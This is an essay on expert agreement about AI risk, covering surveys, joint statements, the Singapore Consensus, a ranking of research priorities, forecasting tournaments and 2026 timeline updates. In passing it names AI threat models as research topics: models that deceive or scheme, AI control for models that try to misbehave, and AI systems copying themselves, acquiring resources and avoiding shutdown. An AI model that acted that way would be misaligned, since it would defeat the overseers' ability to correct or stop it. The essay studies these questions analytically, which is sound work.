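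Two other questions were close to the subjects of the 2023 statements. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which fits well with the one-sentence statement. Seven months after the pause letter, the survey also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose a slower pace, including 5% who chose "much slower", while 27% chose the current pace and 38% a faster one.

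*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, blurs this difference between signatures and surveys. To support its claim of a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, it cites both the signatures from May 2023 and the survey finding that 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The survey is the better evidence, but 62% of its respondents gave a lower figure. Whether it shows a consensus depends on how small a chance still counts as "significant", since 58% gave at least 5%.

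Surveys also have a selection problem. With a 15% response rate, the 38% could in principle correspond to anything from 6% to 91% of everyone who was emailed. Those extremes are very unlikely, because the invitation described the subject only vaguely, most respondents could expect a $50 reward, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. By contrast, people see the text of a joint statement before they decide whether to sign it, so those who disagree are almost certain to be missing.

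An audience's views can differ greatly from the field's. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees of an event at Harvard answered a slightly reworded version of the first question in the table, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. The new wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most AI researchers.

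The journal version contains no answers from after October 2023. AlexChalk (2025) asked online for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 edition "should be out soon". AI has advanced so much since 2023 that researchers might now answer quite differently.

### Experts who take a risk seriously and call it overstated

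Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind such numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the respondents must have agreed with both claims. If Field had published the first claim as a joint statement and everyone who agreed had signed, at least a quarter of the signers would also have thought the risks were overstated. Readers would have seen only the first opinion from the signatures. The two opinions are compatible, since a risk can deserve attention and still be smaller than its loudest critics suggest.

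Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents regard future AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expect it to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. On a five-point scale, academics rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated 3.27 on average, while safety researchers rated it 1.57. A warning circulated only among safety researchers would therefore have seemed to have almost unanimous support. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

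Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Some people may also be unfamiliar with the research because they already find the risks implausible and so don't read about them. When Field had respondents read short passages about AI risk, their opinions barely changed.

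### Making a private worry public

The best argument for joint statements is that they help cautious people speak up. Suppose that a hundred researchers all worry about extinction, but each will say so publicly only if at least ten colleagues do too. Nobody speaks, and each may take the others' silence as a sign that they aren't worried. An anonymous survey would reveal the worry but wouldn't put any names behind it. An organiser can solve this by gathering signatures privately and publishing them all at once, so that nobody has to go first. The Future of Life Institute did something like this in 2023, when it collected hundreds of experts' signatures weeks before publishing the pause letter. Because the organiser chooses whom to approach in private, the list is a poor measure of what the field thinks, but this doesn't weaken the argument.

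Several signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed described their choice in these terms. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought nothing else would have attracted as much attention from the media and regulators.

It's harder to show that the attention changed anything. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed it, believed it had given companies cover to be cautious and slowed them down. Nobody can observe how fast they would have gone without it. AI researchers' opinions seem to have changed little. Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2022 and 2023, before and after both of the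 2023 statements, and the share who wanted safety research to be a higher priority went from 68% to 70%. The share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

Critics object that the statements draw attention to the wrong dangers. A week after the pause letter, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called it misleading and said it ignored real risks in favour of science fiction. They have since argued for treating AI as a "normal" technology. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) take up that idea in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and provide the best evidence for the objection. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked respondents to say in their own words which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risks,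 compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for the effect on jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices have given extreme threats too much prominence, and that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public.

The 3% conflicts less with Grace's results than it seems to, because the two surveys asked different questions. Grace's team described a disaster and asked for its probability, while O'Donovan's asked people to come up with a single worry themselves. Another 4% named the alignment and control of AI, which overlaps with existential risk. Still, someone who really believed in a 10% chance of extinction would probably name it, so many of the researchers who give such a figure may not take it very seriously.

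This evidence doesn't count against the Center for AI Safety's statement, which lists extinction as one priority among several. A researcher whose main worry is misinformation can sign it sincerely. The objection is stronger against the pause letter. Many of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were worried about problems that AI was already causing, and they signed to get people to take those problems seriously. Their signatures lent support to a warning about losing control of AI, which many of them considered a lesser concern.

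## How do AI safety research agendas choose their priorities?

People write research agendas partly to give funders a view on which research should get the next grant. Someone can sign a warning about AI without having such a view. In May 2025, two groups published agendas for technical AI safety research. One group revised a shared text with more than a hundred people, while the other asked 53 specialists to score research areas separately.

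### A text for more than a hundred people

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The organisers produced it in four steps:

1. A planning committee of eight senior researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, prepared a draft. They combined the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review that Bengio chairs, with 13 other sources. Some of these came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.
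2. The organisers sent the draft to everyone attending and asked for comments.
3. The writers revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion in person.
4. They published the result on 8 May.

The attendees came from 11 countries and from groups that seldom write together, such as American AI companies, Chinese universities and the AI safety institutes of Japan, South Korea and the UK. The account of the process doesn't explain how the organisers chose them. It also mentions no vote or consensus threshold, whereas the Asilomar organisers polled their attendees on every principle. The names at the front of the document therefore show who took part, but not how many supported any particular item.

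This kind of process tends to produce long lists. Adding a topic pleases the person who suggested it and costs the others little, but removing one means telling a colleague that her field isn't a priority. The Singapore writers explain that they tried to include suggestions from academia, industry and civil society. They sorted the topics into three areas:

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is.
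- Development covers ways to specify what an AI system should do, build it accordingly and check the result.
- Control covers ways to monitor a system after its release and intervene if it misbehaves.

These areas have 13 sections in total, which the writers do not rank. In *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, IMDA, the government agency that helped run the conference, nonetheless describes their contents as problems "considered to be of highest priority".

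The document deals with disagreement partly by stating it. It says that researchers use the word "alignment" in incompatible ways, and it includes a glossary that applies only to itself. It also quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts think a loss of control over AI in the next several years is implausible, while others think it is likely. Research on the problem stayed on the list anyway, which makes sense because people who disagree about a risk can all want a test that would help show who is right. They would still disagree about how much of a limited budget to spend on that research, and nobody asked the attendees to divide a budget.

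There are good reasons not to rank the priorities. The companies and countries at the conference compete with each other, and the writers wanted to identify research that rivals could share, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Newcomers can use the list to see what the field covers. Officials can also see that Chinese and American scientists worked on the same text, which they might not have done if the organisers had made them argue over which priority came first.

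After a second conference, the organisers used much the same process to write *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had convinced them that prevention wasn't enough. They also picked out about 35 urgent priorities across seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to child safety, but again didn't rank them, so a funder with money for three projects would still have to make most of the choice alone.

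### Scores from people who didn't confer

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) set out to provide the ranking that earlier overviews lacked. They worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to list 105 research areas from published reviews, and refined the list with about 15 experts. They invited 515 researchers to take part, mostly people whose papers they had used as examples of each area, and 53 (about 10%) did.

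Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

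The final score, which O'Brien and colleagues call "promise", is

average importance × average tractability,

so the maximum is 25.

Respondents answered the survey once, online and anonymously. It showed them a description of each area but nobody else's ratings, so any agreement it found can't have come from feedback.

| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
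|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception and scheming | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 45 | Verifiable architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
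| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The survey had 53 respondents, but only about five of them rated each area on average. Of the 76 areas in the ranking, 37 had five or fewer importance ratings, and the most-rated area had 16. The first-place area's rank depends on three people who all answered 5. If one of them had answered 3, the area would have come sixth. O'Brien and colleagues call their results "directional" and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many.

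The ranking leaves out the other 29 areas because each had at most two ratings for importance or for tractability. These include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Two of the 29 are preventing AI from concentrating power, which was the second most common concern in the 2025 Delphi study, and testing how well AI can automate AI research, which the 2026 Singapore Consensus lists as a priority. Too few specialists in the omitted areas replied, and 84% of the respondents who named their field came from machine learning or computer science. Someone who reads only the list of top-ranked areas can't tell whether a missing area was rated low or had too few ratings to be ranked.

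That list of winners also doesn't match the stated rule for inclusion. O'Brien and colleagues write that they included only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions. Fifteen areas in their full results meet that standard, but the 15 they printed are the ones with the highest promise scores. Two of those average below 4 on tractability, and two areas that qualify, ranked 16th and 19th, are missing.

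Raters agreed closely on some areas and hardly at all on others. O'Brien and colleagues measured disagreement with the variance, the square of the standard deviation, averaged over the two questions. It was 0.29 for detecting hidden abilities in AI models and 2.80 for building verifiable architectures, where developers try to design AI systems whose safety they can prove. Picking answers from 1 to 5 at random would give a variance of about 2, so the 12 raters of verifiable architectures were more divided than if they had answered at random. Some must have rated the area very high and others very low, so its middling score describes neither group well.

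A deeper problem with the scoring formula is that it doesn't measure how much each extra dollar of research would reduce risk, which is what O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know. The importance rating records how strongly an expert agrees with a statement, not how large the benefit would be. An expert could give a 5 both to a problem whose solution would halve the risk and to one whose solution would cut it by a tenth. Tractability measures progress on the research problem rather than any reduction in risk. Multiplying the two ratings favors areas that do well on both, which is sensible for a shortlist, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice as much safety for the money as a score of 10.

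The formula also favours small, quick projects. Controlling access to an AI model's internal files scored 4.75 for importance, among the highest in the survey, but came 44th because raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much. That ranking may suit a small foundation, but it is a poor guide for a government with a billion dollars to spend. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this and list such areas separately as long-term opportunities.

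### Do the two agendas support each other?

Most of the survey's top areas also appear in the Singapore Consensus, including tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring of AI agents and the risks of many agents interacting. The theory of how neural networks learn, which came last in the survey, has no section of its own there. This shows only limited agreement, because the Singapore Consensus covers most of the field and was bound to include most of the survey's top areas. It would have openly disagreed with the survey only if it had left out something the specialists rated highly.

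The survey shows a disagreement that the Singapore list does not. The Singapore text gives "guaranteed safety by design" its own section and cites a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and others. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, three of the eight people who prepared the Singapore draft, co-wrote that paper, which is a founding document for the approach. O'Brien and colleagues used the same paper as an example of verifiable architectures, the area that divided their raters most. The three may well be right about the approach, and the Singapore text says that such methods can't yet give strong assurances about the most advanced AI systems. But it doesn't show how sharply specialists disagree about whether the approach deserves funding.

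Neither group copied the other's conclusions. The survey closed on 4 March 2025, more than seven weeks before the conference, and it isn't among the sources for the Singapore draft. But both groups drew on two 2024 reviews of open problems, one led by Usman Anwar and one by Anka Reuel. If both reviews overlooked a topic, it had less chance of appearing in either agenda. The survey's respondents suggested 16 research directions that were missing from its list.

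Some people took part in more than one exercise. The 2025 Delphi study lists 188 authors, seven of whom are also among the roughly 110 contributors to the Singapore text: Stephen Casper, Xiaojian Li, Nicolas Moës, Kwan Yee Ng, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Brian Tse and Rongwu Xu. Saeri and colleagues thank an eighth Singapore contributor, Fazl Barez, for taking part in the panel. These eight make up about 7% of the Singapore contributors and 3% of the 272 panelists. The overlap may be larger, since some panelists stayed anonymous, but these eight couldn't have produced much agreement by themselves.

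Nobody can count the overlap with the survey, because its respondents were anonymous too. If O'Brien and colleagues followed their recruitment rule, they invited at least four Singapore contributors, because Bengio, Casper, Dalrymple and James Petrie were each the first author of an example paper. They also thank two other contributors, Buck Shlegeris and Nouha Dziri, for advice.

The shared sources probably matter more than the shared names. The 24 risks in the Delphi study came from Peter Slattery's catalogue of AI risks, which was also a source for the Singapore draft. Slattery helped run the Delphi study, and Reuel, whose review was a source for both agendas, sat on its panel. Hundreds of people answered separately in these exercises, but they worked from categories already set out in a few documents.

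### Why a large panel can be worth ten people

A standard formula shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. If each expert's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two experts have an average correlation of r, then the average of n answers has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If m experts made fully independent errors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

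m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For the 272 Delphi experts and r = 0.1, this is 272 / 28.1, or about ten. The value 0.1 is only an illustration. Estimating r would require many similar questions with known answers, which don't exist for research priorities.

| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 53 | 53 | 34.9 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| 272 | 272 | 73.3 | 9.7 | 3.3 |

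The panel can never be worth more than 1/r independent experts, however many people join. With r = 0.1, doubling the Delphi panel to 544 would raise its value from 9.7 independent experts to 9.8. Adding ten outsiders would help far more if their errors had the same correlation with each other but none with the panel's. They would be worth about five independent experts, bringing the total to about 15 if the organisers weighted each group correctly.

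Correlation among raters matters much less in small groups. The five or so people who rated a typical area in O'Brien's survey would still be equivalent to 3.6 independent raters, so the main way to improve that survey is to recruit more raters. Improving a panel as large as the Delphi one requires recruiting different kinds of people.

Experts can disagree widely and still share a mistake. The Delphi experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. If their errors were correlated at r = 0.1, the error they all shared would typically be about 9 points. The published 95% interval around the panel's average runs from 17% to 26%, but it accounts only for differences between individuals. Allowing for a shared error of that size as well would widen the interval to about 3% to 40%.

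### Shared funders, programmes and forums

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, examines how AI safety researchers come to share beliefs. They argue that people interested in existential risk and people interested in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, have merged into a single community. In their account, its members recruit newcomers and produce knowledge in ways that reinforce each other, through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) draws on their work to discuss the risk of an intellectual monoculture.

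The links between funders and agendas are easy to find. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, developed "AI control", a set of methods for using AI models safely even if they try to misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues report that its funders included Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, and the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark, who leads that institute, was on the Singapore planning committee, and Shlegeris of Redwood was a contributor. The Singapore text includes AI control, which came 15th in the survey. None of this is improper, since people usually fund work they believe in, but it means that a funder's support and its grantee's support are not two independent opinions.

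Several organisations that fund safety research also had staff among the Singapore contributors. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, awards grants for alignment research with Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, the government research agency ARIA and others. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million in 2025. The four funders named here all had people on the Singapore list, as did the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, AI developers and philanthropists have put more than $10 million into the AI Safety Fund.

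Training programmes create similar links. For example, one fellowship programme paid for Field's survey and supplied most of its safety researchers. A researcher may find her first mentor, grant and colleagues through one such programme, and that probably affects which problems she finds promising.

These links don't show that the researchers are wrong, or even that r is high. Any small field with few funders will have links like these, even if its members think independently. The Singapore contributors also included many people from outside the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe, such as Chinese academics and officials from several governments. If everyone in the field had absorbed the same views, O'Brien's raters would hardly have disagreed so much over verifiable architectures. O'Brien and colleagues, who work in the field, list "network bias" as a possible distortion in their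 sample. They also warn that funders without a ranking may favour the best-known laboratories and the prevailing approaches, and crowd out better work.

Errors in widely read findings spread further when nobody checks them. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external testing of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. This was a pilot with one coder, and given its margin of error, up to 28% of such papers could contain an independent check. The measure is also harsh, because other teams usually replicate a result after publication, too late for the original paper to cite them. Counting later replications of well-known results would better test whether errors get corrected before the next panel relies on those results.

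### Has either agenda moved any money?

Both groups wanted to influence spending. O'Brien and colleagues urge the US Congress and the National Science Foundation to fund the areas that scored best. *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, an invitation to a workshop on updating the consensus text, promised participants a say in priorities that "will guide funding and policy decisions across the world". The 2026 Singapore Consensus more modestly expresses "hope" that it can inform research funding.

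The most direct evidence that either agenda has attracted money comes from a speech by a Singaporean minister. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) welcomed "offers of funding" for research projects that the Singapore process had prioritised, but named no funder, sum or project. The offers may not have led to grants, and the funders might have supported the same work anyway. The agendas' influence on spending remains an assumption until a funder names a grant it made because of one of them.

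The agendas may follow funding as much as they guide it. Areas with more funding employ more researchers, who write more papers, and O'Brien and colleagues recruited their raters mainly from people who had published papers. The area with the most raters, detecting hidden abilities in AI models, overlaps with two of the 21 topics in a $40 million Open Philanthropy call for proposals that closed before the survey came out. The Singapore planning committee used the UK institute's list of funding priorities as a source. If the institute later funds research on those topics, its grants will match the Singapore text even if nobody at the institute has read it.

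Funding data could help test whether the survey influenced funders. "Control mechanisms for untrusted models" and "Transparency, information asymmetries, and communication protocols" had the same averages for importance and tractability, and so the same promise score of 17, but the first came 15th and made the printed list of top areas, while the second came 16th and missed it. If funders follow the list, areas just inside it should have gained more new money since May 2025 than areas just outside it. A fair comparison would have to allow for earlier trends, because AI control already had several funders before the survey.

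## Do AI risk experts agree more after arguing with each other?

Neither of the 2025 research agendas gave anyone much reason to change a colleague's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute had tried to do that in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and skilled forecasters argued about threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to persuade each other. If hearing each other's arguments leads experts to agree, the participants' views should have moved closer together by the end.

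The tournament had 169 participants. About half were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The rest were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests about the near future. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study that uses the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters, describes how the groups mixed:

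1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They joined online groups of their own kind, so superforecasters talked only to superforecasters and specialists only to specialists.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists. Everyone debated again and then gave new individual forecasts.

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had an incentive to forecast accurately and to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

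The AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in the debate.

So debate alone doesn't produce agreement, even when it lasts four months and participants are rewarded for persuading each other. Agreement in other exercises therefore looks more dependent on who took part and what the organisers asked. If the institute had invited only AI specialists, readers would have seen an estimate of 3% without learning that people with better forecasting records put the risk far lower. If it had invited both groups but offered a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely",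 the typical member of each group would probably have chosen "very unlikely", and the groups would have appeared to agree.

Karger and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-term forecasts. An organiser who makes the same mistake could invite mostly worried people and think they were a typical sample.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

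The institute then tried a smaller, more focused format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the evidence that would settle their dispute. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 22 participants, brought together because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group were all specialists, and the sceptical group were mainly superforecasters.

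The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about how much risk AI poses by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the working version of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point, on average.

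Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. The size of their disagreement depended heavily on the question, however.

| Question | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 20% | 0.12% |
| Will AI do severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years? | 40% | 30% |

The second question covered a wider range of outcomes, including a large fall in population or in people's well-being. The groups nearly agreed on it, whereas their answers to the first question differed by a factor of about 170. An organiser could have given readers opposite impressions of the same 22 people by choosing one question or the other.

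The sceptics apparently expected most of the danger to come later. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, which is more than twenty times what they gave for an existential catastrophe. Some of that difference comes from the wider definition, but 80,000 Hours also says the dispute stems partly from views on the speed of change. Sceptics tended to expect gradual change, while concerned experts expected it to be fast. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that somebody would build powerful AI by 2100.

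Nearly all the sceptics were forecasters and all the concerned participants were specialists, so the study can't show whether the groups disagreed because of their training or for some other reason. The researchers had also recruited people with more extreme views than the typical tournament participant, which makes the lack of movement less surprising. The sample of 22 people is too small to represent either side.

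### Were both sides just stubborn?

Karger and colleagues suspect that many tournament participants were looking for support for what they already believed. They argue that people who weighed the evidence methodically would have changed each other's minds more, and that nobody had to fear an embarrassing score on a question about 2100. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where they could soon be proved wrong.

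More charitably, that pattern could reflect a belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable, which would justify ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones. It's harder to excuse these participants for overestimating other people's forecasts, since they had months to find out what the others thought.

The gap in percentage points is also a poor measure of whether people learned anything. Suppose both groups in the adversarial collaboration accept a new finding that is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Each participant should multiply her odds by five. A sceptic then goes from 0.12% to 0.6%, and a concerned participant goes from 20% to 56%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 55, even though both responded correctly to the same evidence. Evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is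 coming to bring the sceptic up to 20%, and few arguments about machines that don't exist yet are that strong.

This defence has a limit, because neither side in the real debates moved even moderately. Scientists in other fields seem to change their minds somewhat more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave more complicated answers. One respondent said that joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held. The AI participants couldn't test predictions about 2100 by experiment, so they had to rely on arguments that many of them had probably heard before. Some stubbornness seems likely, but without decisive evidence, open-minded people would have kept disagreeing too.

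### The specialists did better on AI

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers compare the two groups on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

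| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists thought each result was two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios could be multiplied, and the evidence would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the specialists by only about 3 to 1.

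The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the specialists by more. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

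Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists working in their own field were about equally accurate, so sceptics can't dismiss the specialists as the weaker forecasters. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-term estimates of risk, so the answers don't show whom to believe about extinction. The specialists' better forecasts of AI test results therefore don't prove them right about 2100.

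### The same people, nine months later

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Unlike the tournament, it can show how people respond to new events when they haven't been asked to debate their opponents.

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. It repeated the question in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers of the people who replied both times.

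| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both averages rose, and the superforecasters finished slightly above where the experts had begun. If the two groups had simply moved towards each other, the experts' average would have fallen. The rise in both would be expected if people were responding to the same news about AI, but the averages can't rule out that they picked up the same change of mood from the same commentators.

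These results weaken the idea that superforecasters won't change their minds about AI. But the change was modest, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The question was also about AI's importance, not its danger.

In the next survey, from May to June 2026, the two groups gave similar answers about a major accident or attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster saw a 70% chance. The experts' answers about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity depended on how fast AI advances before 2030.

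| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the concerned and sceptical groups both accepted these figures, but the concerned group was certain of rapid progress and the sceptical group of slow progress, their estimates for 2100 would differ by a factor of five. In the adversarial collaboration they differed by a factor of 170, so disagreement about the pace of AI up to 2030 can't explain most of the gap. The two groups must also have disagreed about what happens afterwards, or about how dangerous powerful AI would be. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have come closer to the experts on the largest risks.

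Some of the panel's questions are about whether panelists will agree. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and 2050 as the likely year if they do. The superforecasters gave 2047. In a similar question, the institute had asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average expert expected 23%. When it launched the panel in late 2025, the institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected. An expert who is certain of moderate progress but thinks 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance of a breakthrough that everyone will recognise.

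The panel's tenth survey, which the institute describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits. Forecasters thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy. Someone who saw only the ninth survey could easily think the panel was pessimistic, or optimistic if they saw only the tenth.

### Six forecasters and one report

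In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Less than three months later, the group revised them sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers without it. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

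The six authors used several methods, but they call a METR report the biggest influence on their change of mind. METR had spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

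New evidence gave the authors good reason to change their forecasts, so their convergence wasn't artificial. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, and they calculated that METR's figures implied exactly that. They also didn't simply adopt the view of Kokotajlo, the most extreme member, because he changed his forecast too, and all six ended up expecting the milestone earlier than any of them had before.

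But six people who learn from one report can all be wrong in the same way. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the six would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but people who build a model together and rely on the same measurement surely share many errors. Their other methods help less than one would expect from how many there are. One extends a chart of how much of its own research Anthropic has automated, so it relies on the same company.

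METR's estimate is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

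The forecasters' factor of 1.7 matches 2^0.8, which is one way to credit AI with 80% of a doubling. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. A speed-up of 1.2 would have surprised few people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

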